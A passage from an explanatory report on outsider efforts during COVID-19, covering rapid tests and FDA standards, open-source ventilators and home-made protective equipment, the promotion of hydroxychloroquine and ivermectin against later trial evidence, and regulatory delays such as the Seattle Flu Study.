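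The FDA judged rapid tests mainly as diagnostic tools for individual patients. It generally wanted them to detect at least 80% of the infections that PCR detected. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control set a similar minimum, so the FDA's was not unusually strict. Mina objected to the comparison with PCR, which can still detect viral fragments two weeks after infection. A negative rapid test then counts as a miss, even though the person no longer needs to isolate.

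The agency had serious reasons for caution. Someone with a false negative might visit an elderly parent they would otherwise have avoided. False positives are also a problem, especially when few people are infected. Suppose one person in 500 has the virus, and a million people take a test that is 70% sensitive and gives a false positive 2% of the time. The test will find 1,400 infections and wrongly alarm nearly 20,000 people. A second test can clear most of them, but only if it is easy to get. Frequent testing helps catch missed infections, but each extra round brings more false positives. FDA had also seen bad tests reach the market after it relaxed its requirements that spring.

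FDA authorized BinaxNOW in August 2020, but only for use by health workers and other trained staff. In November it authorized the first test that people could do entirely at home, which needed a prescription and was not an antigen test. In December it authorized an antigen test by the Australian company Ellume for sale without a prescription, at around $30. It did not allow BinaxNOW and another cheap antigen test to be sold over the counter for repeated use until 31 March 2021. Makers no longer had to prove beforehand that such a test worked in people without symptoms, because repeat testing would catch some of the infections that a single test missed.

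That reasoning was very close to Mina's and Larremore's. They had made the case more publicly than anyone and may well have sped up the change, but FDA was also hearing it from other scientists and from test makers. The agency remained wary of the Innova test that Liverpool had used. In June 2021 it told Americans to stop using the test, which it had never authorized, because the company had not shown that it was accurate enough. By then, England had spent two months offering everyone two free rapid tests a week.

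The US government began taking orders for free home tests in January 2022, around the peak of the Omicron wave. Each household could order four, and many arrived after cases had started to fall. Even the billion tests the government promised came to about three per person, which would have lasted about a week if everyone had tested every other day. The US had adopted the kind of test Mina recommended, but it never tried his plan for using it. Mina had left Harvard by the time orders opened and joined eMed, a company that sold supervised home testing.

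## Open-source ventilators and home-made protective equipment

While campaigners for masks and rapid tests asked officials to act, other outsiders made equipment themselves. In March 2020 hospitals feared running out of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who can't, and of protective equipment such as masks, gowns and face shields. Engineers, physicists and hobbyists with 3D printers tried to supply both, usually with open-source designs, which anyone may copy and change for free. Hardly any of their ventilators seem to have been used on patients, but health workers were soon wearing their face shields.

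### Ninety thousand beds

At the start of March 2020, planners for England's National Health Service (NHS) calculated that in a reasonable worst case it could need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators. Hospitals had at most about 7,400 ventilators, including some from ambulances and children's wards. These figures come from *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020), by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. In the US, some forecasters predicted a shortfall of more than 100,000 ventilators.

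Forecasts of ventilator demand are easy to get wrong. Suppose that every day for 60 days, a hospital puts ten new patients on ventilators, and each patient needs the machine for ten days. The hospital treats 600 patients but never needs more than 100 machines at once, so a planner who orders one per patient will order six times as many as it needs.

By 24 March the NHS had cut its worst-case estimate for mid-April to 17,500 beds. On 14 April, around the peak, 2,849 COVID-19 patients and 1,031 other patients in England were on ventilators, and another 2,938 ventilator beds were empty. People designing ventilators in mid-March could not have known this.

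### Why squeezing a bag is not enough

In severe COVID-19, inflammation and fluid make the lungs stiff. A ventilator has to push in enough air to keep the patient alive, but too much volume or pressure injures the lungs further. It also has to control the oxygen concentration, keep some pressure in the lungs between breaths so that the air sacs don't collapse, and sound an alarm if a tube comes loose. When patients begin to breathe for themselves, it has to detect and assist each breath.

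A ventilator may have to run for weeks without a fault. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told MIT News that two weeks of ventilation takes around a million cycles. That estimate is cautious, since 20 to 30 breaths a minute comes to 400,000 to 600,000 cycles, but even 400,000 is a lot for a machine made of 3D-printed parts.

Most of the emergency designs used a motor to squeeze a resuscitation bag, the soft bag that ambulance crews squeeze by hand to push air into a patient. The bags were cheap and plentiful, and they needed no compressed air. Stanford University's *Alternative Approaches* traces the idea to a 2010 MIT design and describes the machines as heavy, hard to assemble and full of moving parts that can fail. The criticism is fair, although the Stanford team was promoting a rival design with a single moving part.

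Stiff lungs are a more basic problem. If a patient's lungs take in 40 millilitres of air for each unit of pressure, a breath of 400 millilitres needs 10 units. If the lungs stiffen and take in only 20 millilitres per unit, the same breath needs 20 units. A machine that always squeezes the bag by the same amount will then double the pressure, while one that stops at 10 units will deliver only half the breath.

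Sensors and software can deal with this. Physicists and doctors in California built a bag-squeezer that could control either volume or pressure, and tested it on an artificial lung. *A Simple Ventilator Designed To Be Used in Shortage Crises* (Akerib, Ames and colleagues, August 2021) describes the machine. But each added sensor and alarm makes the machine more complicated, and the reason for using a bag was its simplicity.

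The best argument for a crude ventilator is that people saved lives in the 1952 polio epidemic by squeezing bags by hand for hours, as Vanderbilt University's *Thoughts on Specifications* points out. But polio mainly paralyses the breathing muscles, so the lungs are much easier to inflate than in severe COVID-19. The polio patients also had somebody beside them the whole time. In 2020 trained staff turned out to be scarcer than ventilators, and a machine that needs constant watching takes more of their time.

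### Three designs and where they went

The MIT engineers revived the bag-squeezing ventilator in March 2020 as the E-Vent. In a statement quoted in Hackaday's *MIT Ventilator Designed With Common Manual Resuscitator Submitted For FDA Testing* (2020), they said it could not replace an intensive-care ventilator, but might free one for a sicker patient or keep someone alive when there was nothing else. They published guidance on the design and warned inexperienced builders not to copy it without clinical help.

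A group of companies in New York turned the E-Vent into a product called the Spiro Wave. According to the Rhode Island School of Design's *Developing a Low-Cost Ventilator*, the city gave them $100,000 for research and agreed to buy 3,000 machines for about $10 million. Each cost about $3,300, compared with $30,000 for a standard ventilator. The FDA authorized the Spiro Wave for emergency use on 17 April, roughly a month after the MIT team formed.

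That was very fast, but still too late. Three days later, *New York Needed Ventilators. So They Developed One in a Month* (The New York Times, 2020) reported that hospital admissions in the city were falling and intensive-care units seemed to have enough machines. In January 2023 the city sold nearly 3,000 "bridge vents", most of them still in their boxes, as scrap metal. It had paid $12 million for them and sold them to a junk dealer for $24,600, or about $8 each, according to THE CITY (2023). The article doesn't name the Spiro Wave, but the number and purpose of the machines match. City officials disputed THE CITY's total for all the surplus goods sold, but their published reply, DCAS's *Recent Reporting on COVID Supply Auctions Included Significant Inaccuracies, Lacked Context*, doesn't mention the ventilators.

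Volunteers working with the Irish engineer Colin Keogh developed OpenLung, another ventilator that squeezes a resuscitation bag. More than 300 engineers, doctors and researchers joined through Facebook, and the group had a prototype in seven days, according to Slashdot's *Open-Source Project Spins Up 3D-Printed Ventilator Validation Prototype In Just One Week*. Ireland's health service was then due to test it. University College Dublin's *UCD engineer leads Irish efforts in global race to build ventilators* (2020) reported that the group had over 600 members by 2 April. Nobody seems to have published the test results, and the group's website still describes the machine as "rapidly advancing toward a finalised model".

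The Mechanical Ventilator Milano got much further. Its designers were mostly particle physicists, who are used to building instruments that control gases precisely. Instead of squeezing a bag, their ventilator used electronic valves to regulate compressed oxygen and air from the hospital's own supply. They worked from the start with doctors and an Italian electronics manufacturer, which built the first production unit on 12 April 2020. The FDA authorized the ventilator for emergency use within weeks, according to UMass Amherst's *FDA Grants Emergency Approval to Simplified Ventilator Designed by Particle Physics Community*.

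The physicists designed the Milano machine and got it certified within a few months. Canada's regulator authorized it that September, and a company there prepared to make 10,000, according to *Health Canada green lights ventilator project* (Craig, 2020). About 7,000 had gone to the national stockpile by February 2021, but Global News reports that the provinces never asked for the vast majority of the stockpile's ventilators because they didn't need them.

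### Britain's Ventilator Challenge

The British government had far more money, and the help of some of the country's best engineering firms, when it tried to get new ventilators. Its appeal to industry on 16 March 2020 drew more than 5,000 responses. A panel of doctors, regulators and officials chose 17 teams to support, some adapting existing machines and others designing new ones. The government covered all their reasonable costs so that no team would delay work until the winners were known.

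It eventually ordered four designs, all based on existing machines. The most successful was an anaesthesia machine that its small manufacturer, Penlon, had modified. Ford, McLaren, Siemens, Airbus and other companies helped build it in large numbers.

| What the government paid for | Number | Cost | Cost per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penlon's modified anaesthesia machine | 11,700 | £116 million | £9,900 |
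| Smiths Medical's transport ventilator | 1,500 | £26 million | £17,300 |
| Two Breas Medical ventilators | 2,000 | £8 million | £4,000 |
| Designs, parts and factory capacity for machines it did not buy | 0 | £113 million | |
| Running the programme | | £14 million | |

Derek Hill, a professor who had advised some of the teams without pay, told the Science Media Centre (2020) that making more of an existing design had worked better than new designs from very talented people with no experience of ventilators. But the *Module 5 Report* (2026) by Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, says that four other suppliers had new designs with prototypes that doctors considered usable. The government didn't order them because by June it no longer needed them.

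The new designs also had to meet a changing specification. Ramani Moonesinghe, a senior NHS doctor, wrote the first version in one working day with her husband, an engineer. It described a very basic machine for keeping huge numbers of people alive. By 10 April the regulator was on its fourth version. Later versions put more emphasis on features such as assisted breathing, because doctors had learned more about the disease. A team that had spent March building the basic machine then had to adapt it.

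Buying from an established manufacturer did not guarantee quality either. In late March the NHS received Chinese transport ventilators, made for moving patients between hospitals. One intensive-care consultant warned that using them on his ward could cause "significant patient harm, including death". The government withdrew them on 19 April and lost about £1.2 million.

Even the winning designs were late, with only about 200 machines from the Challenge ready by the April peak. By mid-September the NHS had received just 2,150 of all the new ventilators the government had acquired. Hallett recommends that experts draw up blueprints before the next emergency, so that regulators can check the designs in advance and manufacturers can agree contracts. John Manners-Bell, a supply-chain expert who gave evidence to the inquiry, thought the big manufacturers might have done more good by finding scarce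 parts for existing ventilator makers.

### How many machines treated patients

Nobody seems to have counted the patients treated on open-source ventilators worldwide, and there may have been none in the US or Europe. In early 2021, American specialists in breathing support knew of no COVID-19 patient in either place who had been treated on one of the new machines with FDA emergency authorization. They could have missed a few patients, but they would probably have heard of a widely used machine. Makery's *What can we learn from the makers* (2021) cites an analysis that found 143 open-source projects worldwide. Most never got beyond a prototype, but others were approved and used. If both accounts are right, the machines that treated patients were probably in poorer countries.

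Read and Poushin, writing on HackerNoon in April 2020, counted at least 70 projects and tried to track their progress. With so many, a lot of the work was probably duplicated. Read, an engineer, admitted that many engineers like him had started before they understood how hard it is to keep a critically ill patient alive.

Demand for ventilators fell for several reasons. Lockdowns slowed the virus, and the US government sent ventilators from its reserve to the worst-hit states. Doctors also later kept more patients on oxygen from a mask, which is gentler and needs a simpler machine. At the start of the pandemic, they had regarded ventilators as one of the main treatments, as the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2020) recalled that October.

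Hospitals and workshops also added ventilators by reusing and repairing existing machines. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston treated over 40 COVID-19 patients on anaesthesia machines. *Rapid establishment of an ICU using anesthesia ventilators during COVID-19 pandemic* (Xi, Chang and Bittner, 2020) describes this as workable but demanding, since anaesthesia staff had to be there to run the machines. In Brazil, a network of workshops repaired 2,516 of the 4,047 disused ventilators it received, according to *Collaborative and Structured Network for Maintenance of Mechanical Ventilators*. Repair was probably a better use of an engineer's time than designing a new ventilator, because doctors already knew the machines and regulators had already approved them.

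Buying a machine that goes unused can still have been a reasonable decision. *Audit finds New York's $453 million medical equipment stockpile mostly unused* (Iversen, 2025) reports that New York State bought 247,343 pieces of medical equipment, from ventilators to X-ray machines, and used three of them during the pandemic. If the city had run out of ventilators, $12 million for 3,000 crude ones would have looked cheap, although they would have suited only the less sick patients, and only if there were staff to watch them.

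The case for simple ventilators is strongest where hospitals have few machines and no large reserve. *Simple and easy to build mechanical ventilator for pandemic health crises* argues that rich countries have improved their preparations, while poorer ones have hardly begun. Designers now have time to test a machine properly, which they did not have in 2020.

### Visors, scrubs and aprons

Protective equipment was a much better project for volunteers than ventilators. A face shield is a sheet of clear plastic on a headband, easy to check and to replace if it breaks. Hospitals needed huge numbers at once, so even a small workshop could help. David Bailey, a family doctor in Wales, told the British inquiry that local people had made scrubs and visors for his practice early in the pandemic, when the health board supplied no scrubs and only some eye protection. He found that the visors were simple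 and cheap and did not get in the way of his work.

Masks and gowns are also easy to make but harder to check, because nobody can tell by looking whether a fabric stops fine particles or keeps out blood. In Britain only one accredited laboratory could test the tightest-fitting medical masks, known as FFP3. By July 2020 the wait to test a surgical gown was three months to a year.

The British government's programme to manufacture protective equipment domestically faced delays from complexity and certification, as ventilator projects had. Five manufacturers delivered their first plastic aprons 25 days after the programme's team formed in April 2020, but the first FFP3 masks did not arrive until September. Some Welsh companies took so long to get their products certified that officials had already bought supplies elsewhere. Visors and aprons were simple and needed little certification, and the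 shortage lasted long enough for people to use them.

The best-known count of what volunteers made comes from Open Source Medical Supplies, a group that began on Facebook and peaked at 74,000 members. It reports 48,392,965 items, which its *Collective Global Impact* page values at $271 million, or about $5.60 each. The data came from 1,800 respondents between March and September 2020, according to Open Source Medical Supplies and Nation of Makers' *Design* (2021), which describes efforts in 86 countries involving more than 42,000 people.

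These numbers are rough. The makers reported their own output, and nobody seems to have checked how many of the items people wore. The average of nearly 27,000 items per respondent suggests that a few large producers made most of them. The count includes factories that had switched to medical supplies as well as people working at home, but it leaves out makers who didn't respond.

*Stitching Together a Solution* (2021), a report on the American efforts, says that Helpful Engineering's volunteers logged about 23 million hours, worth $130 million. Those figures are hard to believe, since they imply more than 11,000 people working full-time for a year, with their time valued at less than $6 an hour. The report's smaller examples are more plausible. Make4Covid, for instance, delivered 120,000 items in six months, many of them to rural hospitals and the Navajo Nation.

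By December 2020 the British government alone held or had ordered 30 billion items, over 600 times the volunteers' total, though the government's figure includes gloves and other disposable items. Volunteers were most useful in the first weeks, before those orders arrived, when some British nurses were making protective clothing out of bin bags.

Quality varied, and no reliable figure seems to exist for how many home-made items were faulty. Researchers have found that groups making medical equipment with few clinician members tend to put action first, sometimes at the expense of safety. Working with a hospital helped. Ohio adopted designs coordinated by UH Ventures, part of a hospital group in Cleveland, as standards of care.

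Commercial suppliers had serious quality problems too, some of them harder for a doctor to spot than the flaws in a crude home-made visor. British inspectors found forged safety certificates, and health workers complained of masks with straps that broke. By April 2022 officials had judged 7.5% of the government's stock unfit to send to health and care workers.

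## Promoters of unproven treatments

Two old drugs, hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, spread much further than home-made ventilators, whose flaws did little harm because most never reached a patient. Doctors could already prescribe both drugs, and small groups of outsiders persuaded the public to ask for them. Large trials later found that neither was an effective treatment for COVID-19.

### From a shared document to the White House

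Hydroxychloroquine treats malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. According to The Week's *How hydroxychloroquine went from a tweeted Google Doc to Trump's favorite COVID-19*, the idea of using it against the new virus came from reports of Chinese trials, a tweet from Nigeria and Facebook posts from France. The idea became popular in the US after 13 March 2020, when James Todaro, a former eye doctor who invested in cryptocurrency, tweeted a Google document he had written with a lawyer, Gregory Rigano.

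*Trading Up the Chain*, a case study of the rumour, traces how the document spread. The document looked like a scientific preprint but contained no original research, and it listed Stanford's medical school among the institutions consulted, which Stanford denied. Elon Musk shared it with his 40 million followers on 16 March, and Rigano appeared on Fox News the same day. He soon told Tucker Carlson's viewers that chloroquine, an older relative of the drug, had a "100% cure rate". On 19 March President Trump told reporters that the early results were very encouraging.

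The 100% figure came from Didier Raoult, a well-known infectious disease specialist in Marseille. He had noticed Todaro's tweet spreading and let him publish Raoult's results two days before Raoult posted them himself. Raoult's team had compared 20 patients on hydroxychloroquine with 16 others. By the sixth day, 70% of the treated patients had no detectable virus in the nose, compared with 12.5% of the others. All six patients who also took the antibiotic azithromycin were clear of detectable virus.

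But the team had not assigned patients at random, and it had left out six treated patients who did not finish the course. Of those six, three went into intensive care and one died. Counting all six as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 54%. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* describes an equally small but randomized trial in which the virus was gone in 13 of 15 patients on the drug and 14 of 15 without it. The journal that published Raoult's study retracted it in December 2024.

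Trump was also pressing officials in private. Reuters' *Pressed by Trump, US pushed unproven coronavirus treatment guidance* (2020) reported that the CDC then published dosing information based on unattributed anecdotes. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, urged caution at a briefing on 20 March, according to *Trump Hypes Potential COVID-19 Drugs, But Evidence So Far Is Slim*. On 28 March, 15 days after Todaro's tweet, the FDA issued an emergency use authorization (EUA) that let hospitals give stockpiled hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to patients who could not join a trial. The agency later took five months to refuse an EUA for fluvoxamine, which had much stronger evidence.

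Doctors in specialties that rarely use the two drugs wrote about 1,100 new prescriptions for them in February 2020 and more than 75,000 in March. People with lupus struggled to get their usual medicine. Todaro and Rigano were not solely to blame. Raoult was already famous and the president was looking for good news, so Americans would probably have heard about the drug within weeks anyway. Still, two people with no money and no relevant expertise helped change national policy in about two weeks, faster than any other small group in the pandemic.

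### The test in British hospitals

RECOVERY, a platform trial run from Oxford, randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25.0% of the usual-care group had died, according to *Current COVID-19 treatments*. The relative risk was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23. The drug may have had no effect on deaths or caused a few, but it is very unlikely to have prevented more than a small number.

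The investigators announced their first results on 5 June 2020, and the FDA revoked the EUA on 15 June. Aronson (2020), in *When I Use a Word . . . Retraction*, thought this "must surely be the end of the road" for the drug.

Its promoters replied that RECOVERY had started treatment too late. They had a point, because antivirals generally work best early, and *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* notes that half of RECOVERY's patients had been ill for nine days or more. But other researchers were already testing early use. In the spring of 2020, David Boulware, who later sought the fluvoxamine EUA, ran a trial with money from private donors. He recruited 821 people over the internet soon after they had been near an infected person, and mailed them either hydroxychloroquine or a placebo. About 12% of those sent hydroxychloroquine and 14% of those sent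 the placebo fell ill, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* reports a British trial in people who were ill at home. Seven of 190 people on the drug went to hospital or died, compared with six of 194 on usual care. Those on the drug recovered about two days sooner, but everyone knew who was taking it, which can affect how people report their symptoms. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on hospital admissions. A 2024 review, *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, examined 11 phase 3 trials of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, most of which had found no significant benefit.

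### Surgisphere

A tiny company also did damage by supplying data against an unproven treatment. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The data came from Surgisphere, a little-known American firm, and supposedly covered 96,000 hospital patients on six continents. According to MORU, a tropical medicine research unit in Bangkok with links to Oxford, regulators in Britain, France and elsewhere asked researchers to pause their trials of the drug. WHO also paused its own testing of the drug.

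More than 180 scientists signed a letter questioning the data behind a *Lancet* study of hydroxychloroquine, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Major Study That Raised Concerns About Hydroxychloroquine Has Been Retracted*. BioEdge noted that Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, looked too small to have assembled such a database. *The Guardian* contacted Australian hospitals whose cooperation Surgisphere would have needed. The company would not give independent auditors the full data. WHO's safety board found no reason to stop its hydroxychloroquine trial, which resumed on 3 June, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. *The Lancet* retracted the paper the next day, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another that used Surgisphere's data.

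WHO lost less than two weeks. MORU's trial, which was testing whether low doses could prevent infection, lost more time because it still had no permission to restart after the retraction. MORU (2020) called the affair "extremely damaging" and asked journals to refuse papers based on data that nobody could inspect. In the trial's results, reported in 2024, people taking the drug had about 15% fewer symptomatic infections, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The retracted claims of May 2020 had therefore delayed research on the one use for which the drug may have had some small value.

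### Two groups of doctors

Ivermectin is a cheap and generally safe treatment for parasites, and two of its discoverers won a Nobel Prize. In April 2020 Australian researchers reported that it stopped the coronavirus in laboratory cells, though at concentrations far higher than an ordinary dose produces in people. A preprint using Surgisphere's data then claimed that it reduced deaths.

Ivermectin's main American promoter was the Front Line COVID-19 Critical Care Alliance (FLCCC), which Paul Marik, Pierre Kory and other intensive-care doctors founded in spring 2020. The group published free treatment protocols that people could download and take to a doctor. In December 2020 Kory told a Senate committee that ivermectin was a "wonder drug" with "miraculous effectiveness".

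America's Frontline Doctors, led by the physician Simone Gold, was more openly political. In July 2020 it released a video in which doctors in white coats said hydroxychloroquine was a cure and nobody needed a mask. Tea Party Patriots, a conservative campaign group, paid for the event. *Trading Up the Chain* says the video reached more than 20 million people within hours, and that the doctors, including Todaro, met Vice President Mike Pence the next day.

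The group later sent its followers to an online service that charged $90 for a consultation. According to hacked records that The Intercept examined, patients paid the service about $6.7 million in two months of 2021. The FLCCC offered its advice for free and was funded by donations, though Kory also treated patients through his own telehealth practice.

Before the pandemic, American pharmacies filled about 3,600 ivermectin prescriptions a week. South Carolina Department of Public Health (2021) cites a peak of 39,000 in the week ending 8 January 2021, a month after Kory's testimony, and more than 88,000 in the week ending 13 August. The testimony probably contributed to the first rise, but infections were also near their peak that winter.

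### The student who opened the data file

Much of the early evidence for ivermectin came from one preprint, posted in November 2020 by Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues. It reported about 90% fewer deaths among patients who took the drug. Researchers who pooled ivermectin trials relied heavily on the preprint because the other trials were small.

Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, read the preprint for a class assignment in 2021 and noticed that parts of the introduction seemed to be copied from elsewhere. He got into the raw data, which was online behind the password 1234. The numbers didn't match the published results, and some of the patients recorded as deaths in the study had died before it began. Other researchers found what looked like duplicated patients. The preprint server withdrew the paper that July. Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool,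 who had published a favourable pooled analysis, redid it without the suspect studies and the weakest ones, and no longer found a reduction in deaths.

Two large randomized trials that had also tested fluvoxamine, TOGETHER and NIH's ACTIV-6, then gave a much clearer answer.

| Trial | Daily dose per kilogram of body weight | Outcome | Ivermectin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER (2022) | 0.4 mg for 3 days | Hospital, or more than six hours in an emergency unit | 100 of 679 (14.7%) | 111 of 679 (16.3%) |
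| ACTIV-6, first test (2022) | 0.4 mg for 3 days | Typical time to recovery | 12 days | 13 days |
| ACTIV-6, second test (2023) | 0.6 mg for 6 days | Typical time to recovery | 11 days | 11 days |

None of these differences is statistically significant. TOGETHER's result is compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in risk to a 16% increase, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. The promoters objected that the dose was too low and the course too short, but ACTIV-6's second test tripled the total dose and also found no benefit.

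### What the promoters got right

The promoters argued that nobody had a financial reason to test old drugs, since no company could profit from a patent. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the US health secretary, has gone further, accusing the FDA of suppressing anything that improves health and "can't be patented by Pharma". The promoters were right about the missing financial incentive, which had also been a problem for fluvoxamine.

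They could also point to official mistakes. Health officials had told the public that masks didn't work, and *The Lancet* had published bad data against hydroxychloroquine. The FLCCC had a success of its own. In May 2020 Kory urged senators to support steroids for severely ill patients, while the WHO advised against using them routinely. A month later the RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

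Their last argument was that people were dying while scientists waited for trials, and that a doctor had little to lose by giving a familiar drug that was safe and might work. But even a rare side effect can outweigh a small chance of benefit. If a disease kills 25 of every 100 hospital patients, and a drug has a 10% chance of preventing five of those deaths, the drug saves half a life per 100 patients on average. If its side effects kill one patient in 100, it does more harm than good. Doctors would be unlikely to notice, because even if the drug had no benefit, 26 patients in 100 would die instead of 25.

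Doctors could also treat patients while testing a drug. In a randomized trial, many patients get the drug right away, and doctors learn how to treat later patients by comparing them with those who didn't get it. The RECOVERY trial produced results on both hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone within about three months. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020) estimates that the trial's speed prevented at least 200 deaths among British hospital patients.

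Fast Grants, 1Day Sooner and the mask campaigners shared much of this reasoning. They also thought that officials were too slow and that delay was killing people. In April 2020 it would have been hard to tell them from the promoters by their arguments, but their conduct differed more. TOGETHER's team wrote down in advance what result would make it drop a drug, and it dropped hydroxychloroquine in 2020. Boulware published his disappointing result within weeks. Alvea released the full data from its failed vaccine trial, and 1Day Sooner admitted that it might have been wrong about COVID-19.

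The FLCCC never said what evidence would change its mind, and it responded to each failed trial with a new complaint about dose or timing. In November 2021 a journal retracted its founders' paper on their hospital protocol, because the hospital involved said its death rate was 10.5%, not the 6.1% in the paper.

These tests of conduct don't perfectly separate good causes from bad ones. Masks4All also ran no trial, set no conditions for giving up, and exaggerated its evidence. Its advice was less dangerous mainly because cloth masks carry almost no risk of poisoning.

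### How much harm

The best evidence of direct harm comes from a randomized trial in Brazil that compared two doses of chloroquine in 81 severely ill patients. By day 13, 16 of the 41 patients on the high dose had died, compared with 6 of the 40 on the low dose. The trial was small and the high-dose patients were older, so the dose may not explain the whole gap. The trial also provides little evidence about hydroxychloroquine at the doses most people took.

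The estimate that hydroxychloroquine killed about 17,000 hospital patients in six countries during the first wave is not reliable enough to use. It comes from a widely reported study that multiplied rough estimates of how many people took the drug by the 11% increase in the risk of death found in pooled trials. The journal retracted the study in 2024 over unreliable data and assumptions.

Most of the evidence of harm from ivermectin comes from calls to poison centres and individual cases. By July 2021, American centres were receiving about five times as many calls about the drug as before the pandemic. CDC (2021) warned that overdoses can cause confusion, seizures, coma and death, and described an adult who drank an injectable version made for cattle. Calls are weak evidence of lasting injury, since they show only that somebody was worried or ill. The number of calls was also small compared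 with 88,000 prescriptions a week.

The promoters may have done more harm by leading people to skip vaccines or effective treatment. America's Frontline Doctors campaigned against masks and vaccines, and an unvaccinated person who relied on ivermectin in the autumn of 2021 was taking a serious risk. But people who already distrusted vaccines also sought out the drug, so it is very hard to estimate how many would have been vaccinated if they had never heard of it.

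### Ivermectin in 2026

The trials did not end the demand for ivermectin. In 2022 Tennessee became the first state to let adults buy it without seeing a doctor, according to KFF Health News' *Tennessee Pharmacies Sell Potent Ivermectin*. A physician signs one agreement that serves as a prescription for all of a pharmacy's customers. Denise Sibley, who campaigned for the law, says she has signed as many as 40. Some pharmacies sell pills 10 or 20 times as strong as a standard tablet. Marik defended the bill as a safety measure, because people were buying animal versions from farm stores. Even so, Tennessee's poison centre took more than 60 calls about possible ivermectin poisoning in 2025, the most since 2021.

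Arkansas, Idaho, Louisiana and Texas passed similar laws in 2025, and legislators have introduced or debated bills in at least 24 other states. The Texas law took effect on 4 December 2025 (The Texas Tribune, *Bill making ivermectin an over-the-counter drug signed by Gov. Greg Abbott*, 2025). It protects pharmacists from lawsuits if they act prudently and follow the state pharmacy board's procedures (Texas Legislature, *Health and Safety Code*). But the law was still held up in rulemaking in June 2026 (Langford, *Three Texas health priorities have hit roadblocks*, 2026). A Missouri bill would let people buy both ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine over the counter without consulting a pharmacist (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 2594*).

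The promoters have lost professional standing but gained political allies. The American Board of Internal Medicine revoked the certifications of Kory, Marik and Sibley. Marik no longer holds a medical licence, though Sibley does. The FLCCC, now called the Independent Medical Alliance, took in $4.4 million in 2024 and promotes ivermectin for flu and cancer as well as COVID-19.

According to Bragman (2026), in *Children's Health Defense 'Expert' Who Blamed Measles Deaths on Medical Malpractice*, Kory has left the group and works mainly with Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine organization that Kennedy used to lead. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Kory was immune from a lawsuit over the death of an elderly COVID-19 patient. Bragman's headline overstates the ruling by saying the court found that he had caused the death. LAW.co's *Waters v. Kory* (2026) shows that the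 judges took the family's allegations as true to decide whether the law protected him. They made no finding of malpractice, and the drug at issue was the steroid prednisone, not ivermectin.

Harvey Risch, a retired Yale epidemiologist who promoted hydroxychloroquine, now chairs the President's Cancer Panel. *Chair of President's Cancer Panel Co-Authors Ivermectin Cancer Study* (Bragman, 2026) reports that Risch is also chief epidemiologist of a company that sells ivermectin combined with another antiparasitic drug. He co-wrote a study of the combination in the company's cancer patients. The study had no control group, relied on patients' reports of their own disease, and lost track of a third of the patients. Risch said the results needed confirmation in a more formal study.

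The National Cancer Institute has begun laboratory work on whether ivermectin kills cancer cells. Its director said in January 2026 that there were "enough reports of it, enough interest in it" to justify a study, according to KFF Health News' *US Cancer Institute Studying Ivermectin’s ‘Ability To Kill Cancer Cells’*. Earlier laboratory research had shown some effect on tumour cells, but adding ivermectin to immunotherapy produced no significant benefit in a small trial in people with advanced breast cancer. One of the institute's scientists complained that the new study was taking money from more promising research.

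## Regulatory permission as a limit on outside efforts

Doctors needed no new permission to prescribe ivermectin for COVID-19, and its promoters spread its use quickly. People with a new test or a planned drug trial first needed approval from an agency or committee, and many waited weeks or months for a decision. The founders of Fast Grants blamed university committees for stopping most of their American drug trials and the FDA for approving rapid tests too slowly. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that regulators are too cautious because the public blames them for approving harmful products but can't identify the people who died waiting for good ones.

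Complaints like these support a broader claim that outsiders had enough money and ideas in 2020 but lacked regulatory permission, which alone would have let them achieve more. This is largely right about tests but fits most other cases poorly. In the Fast Grants founders' own survey, most recipients said they had needed the money, which also counts against the claim.

### The flu study that tested without clearance

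When the first confirmed American case of COVID-19 appeared near Seattle in January 2020, Helen Chu, an infectious disease expert in the city, had a way to find out whether the virus was spreading there. Her team's Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs from local people with respiratory symptoms, some of whom swabbed themselves at home. The team also had a coronavirus test but needed permission to use it on the swabs.

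The New York Times' *'It's Just Everywhere Already'* (2020) reports that Washington's state epidemiologist supported the request, but the CDC told the team to ask the FDA. The FDA could not agree because the study's research laboratories were not certified to test patients, and certification could take months. Officials also objected that participants had not explicitly permitted this use of their swabs, though they had agreed to tests for flu and "other respiratory pathogens".

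On 25 February the team started testing anyway. It soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled, then the first documented case of community spread in the US. The researchers told local health officials, although the rules did not allow them to share the result.

*Research ethics in a pandemic* (Doerr and Wagner, 2020) reports that the CDC and FDA next ordered the team to stop testing stored swabs, but said it could test new ones if participants signed a clearer consent form. The university's ethics committee then decided that the team had a duty to test all the swabs. On 9 March state regulators stopped the work again. When the team finished, it had found the virus in 25 of 2,353 people.

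The wait in February may have done less harm than it seems. The team estimated that infections in Seattle were doubling every six days. One of the study's supporters was already writing to the CDC on 10 February, but at that rate the area had less than a fifth as many infections then as on 25 February. Testing from the earlier date would probably have found the first local case only a few days sooner. The interruptions in March seem to have done more harm. The team thought about 1,100 people in the area had the virus by then, while the county had confirmed only 190 cases, according to GeekWire.

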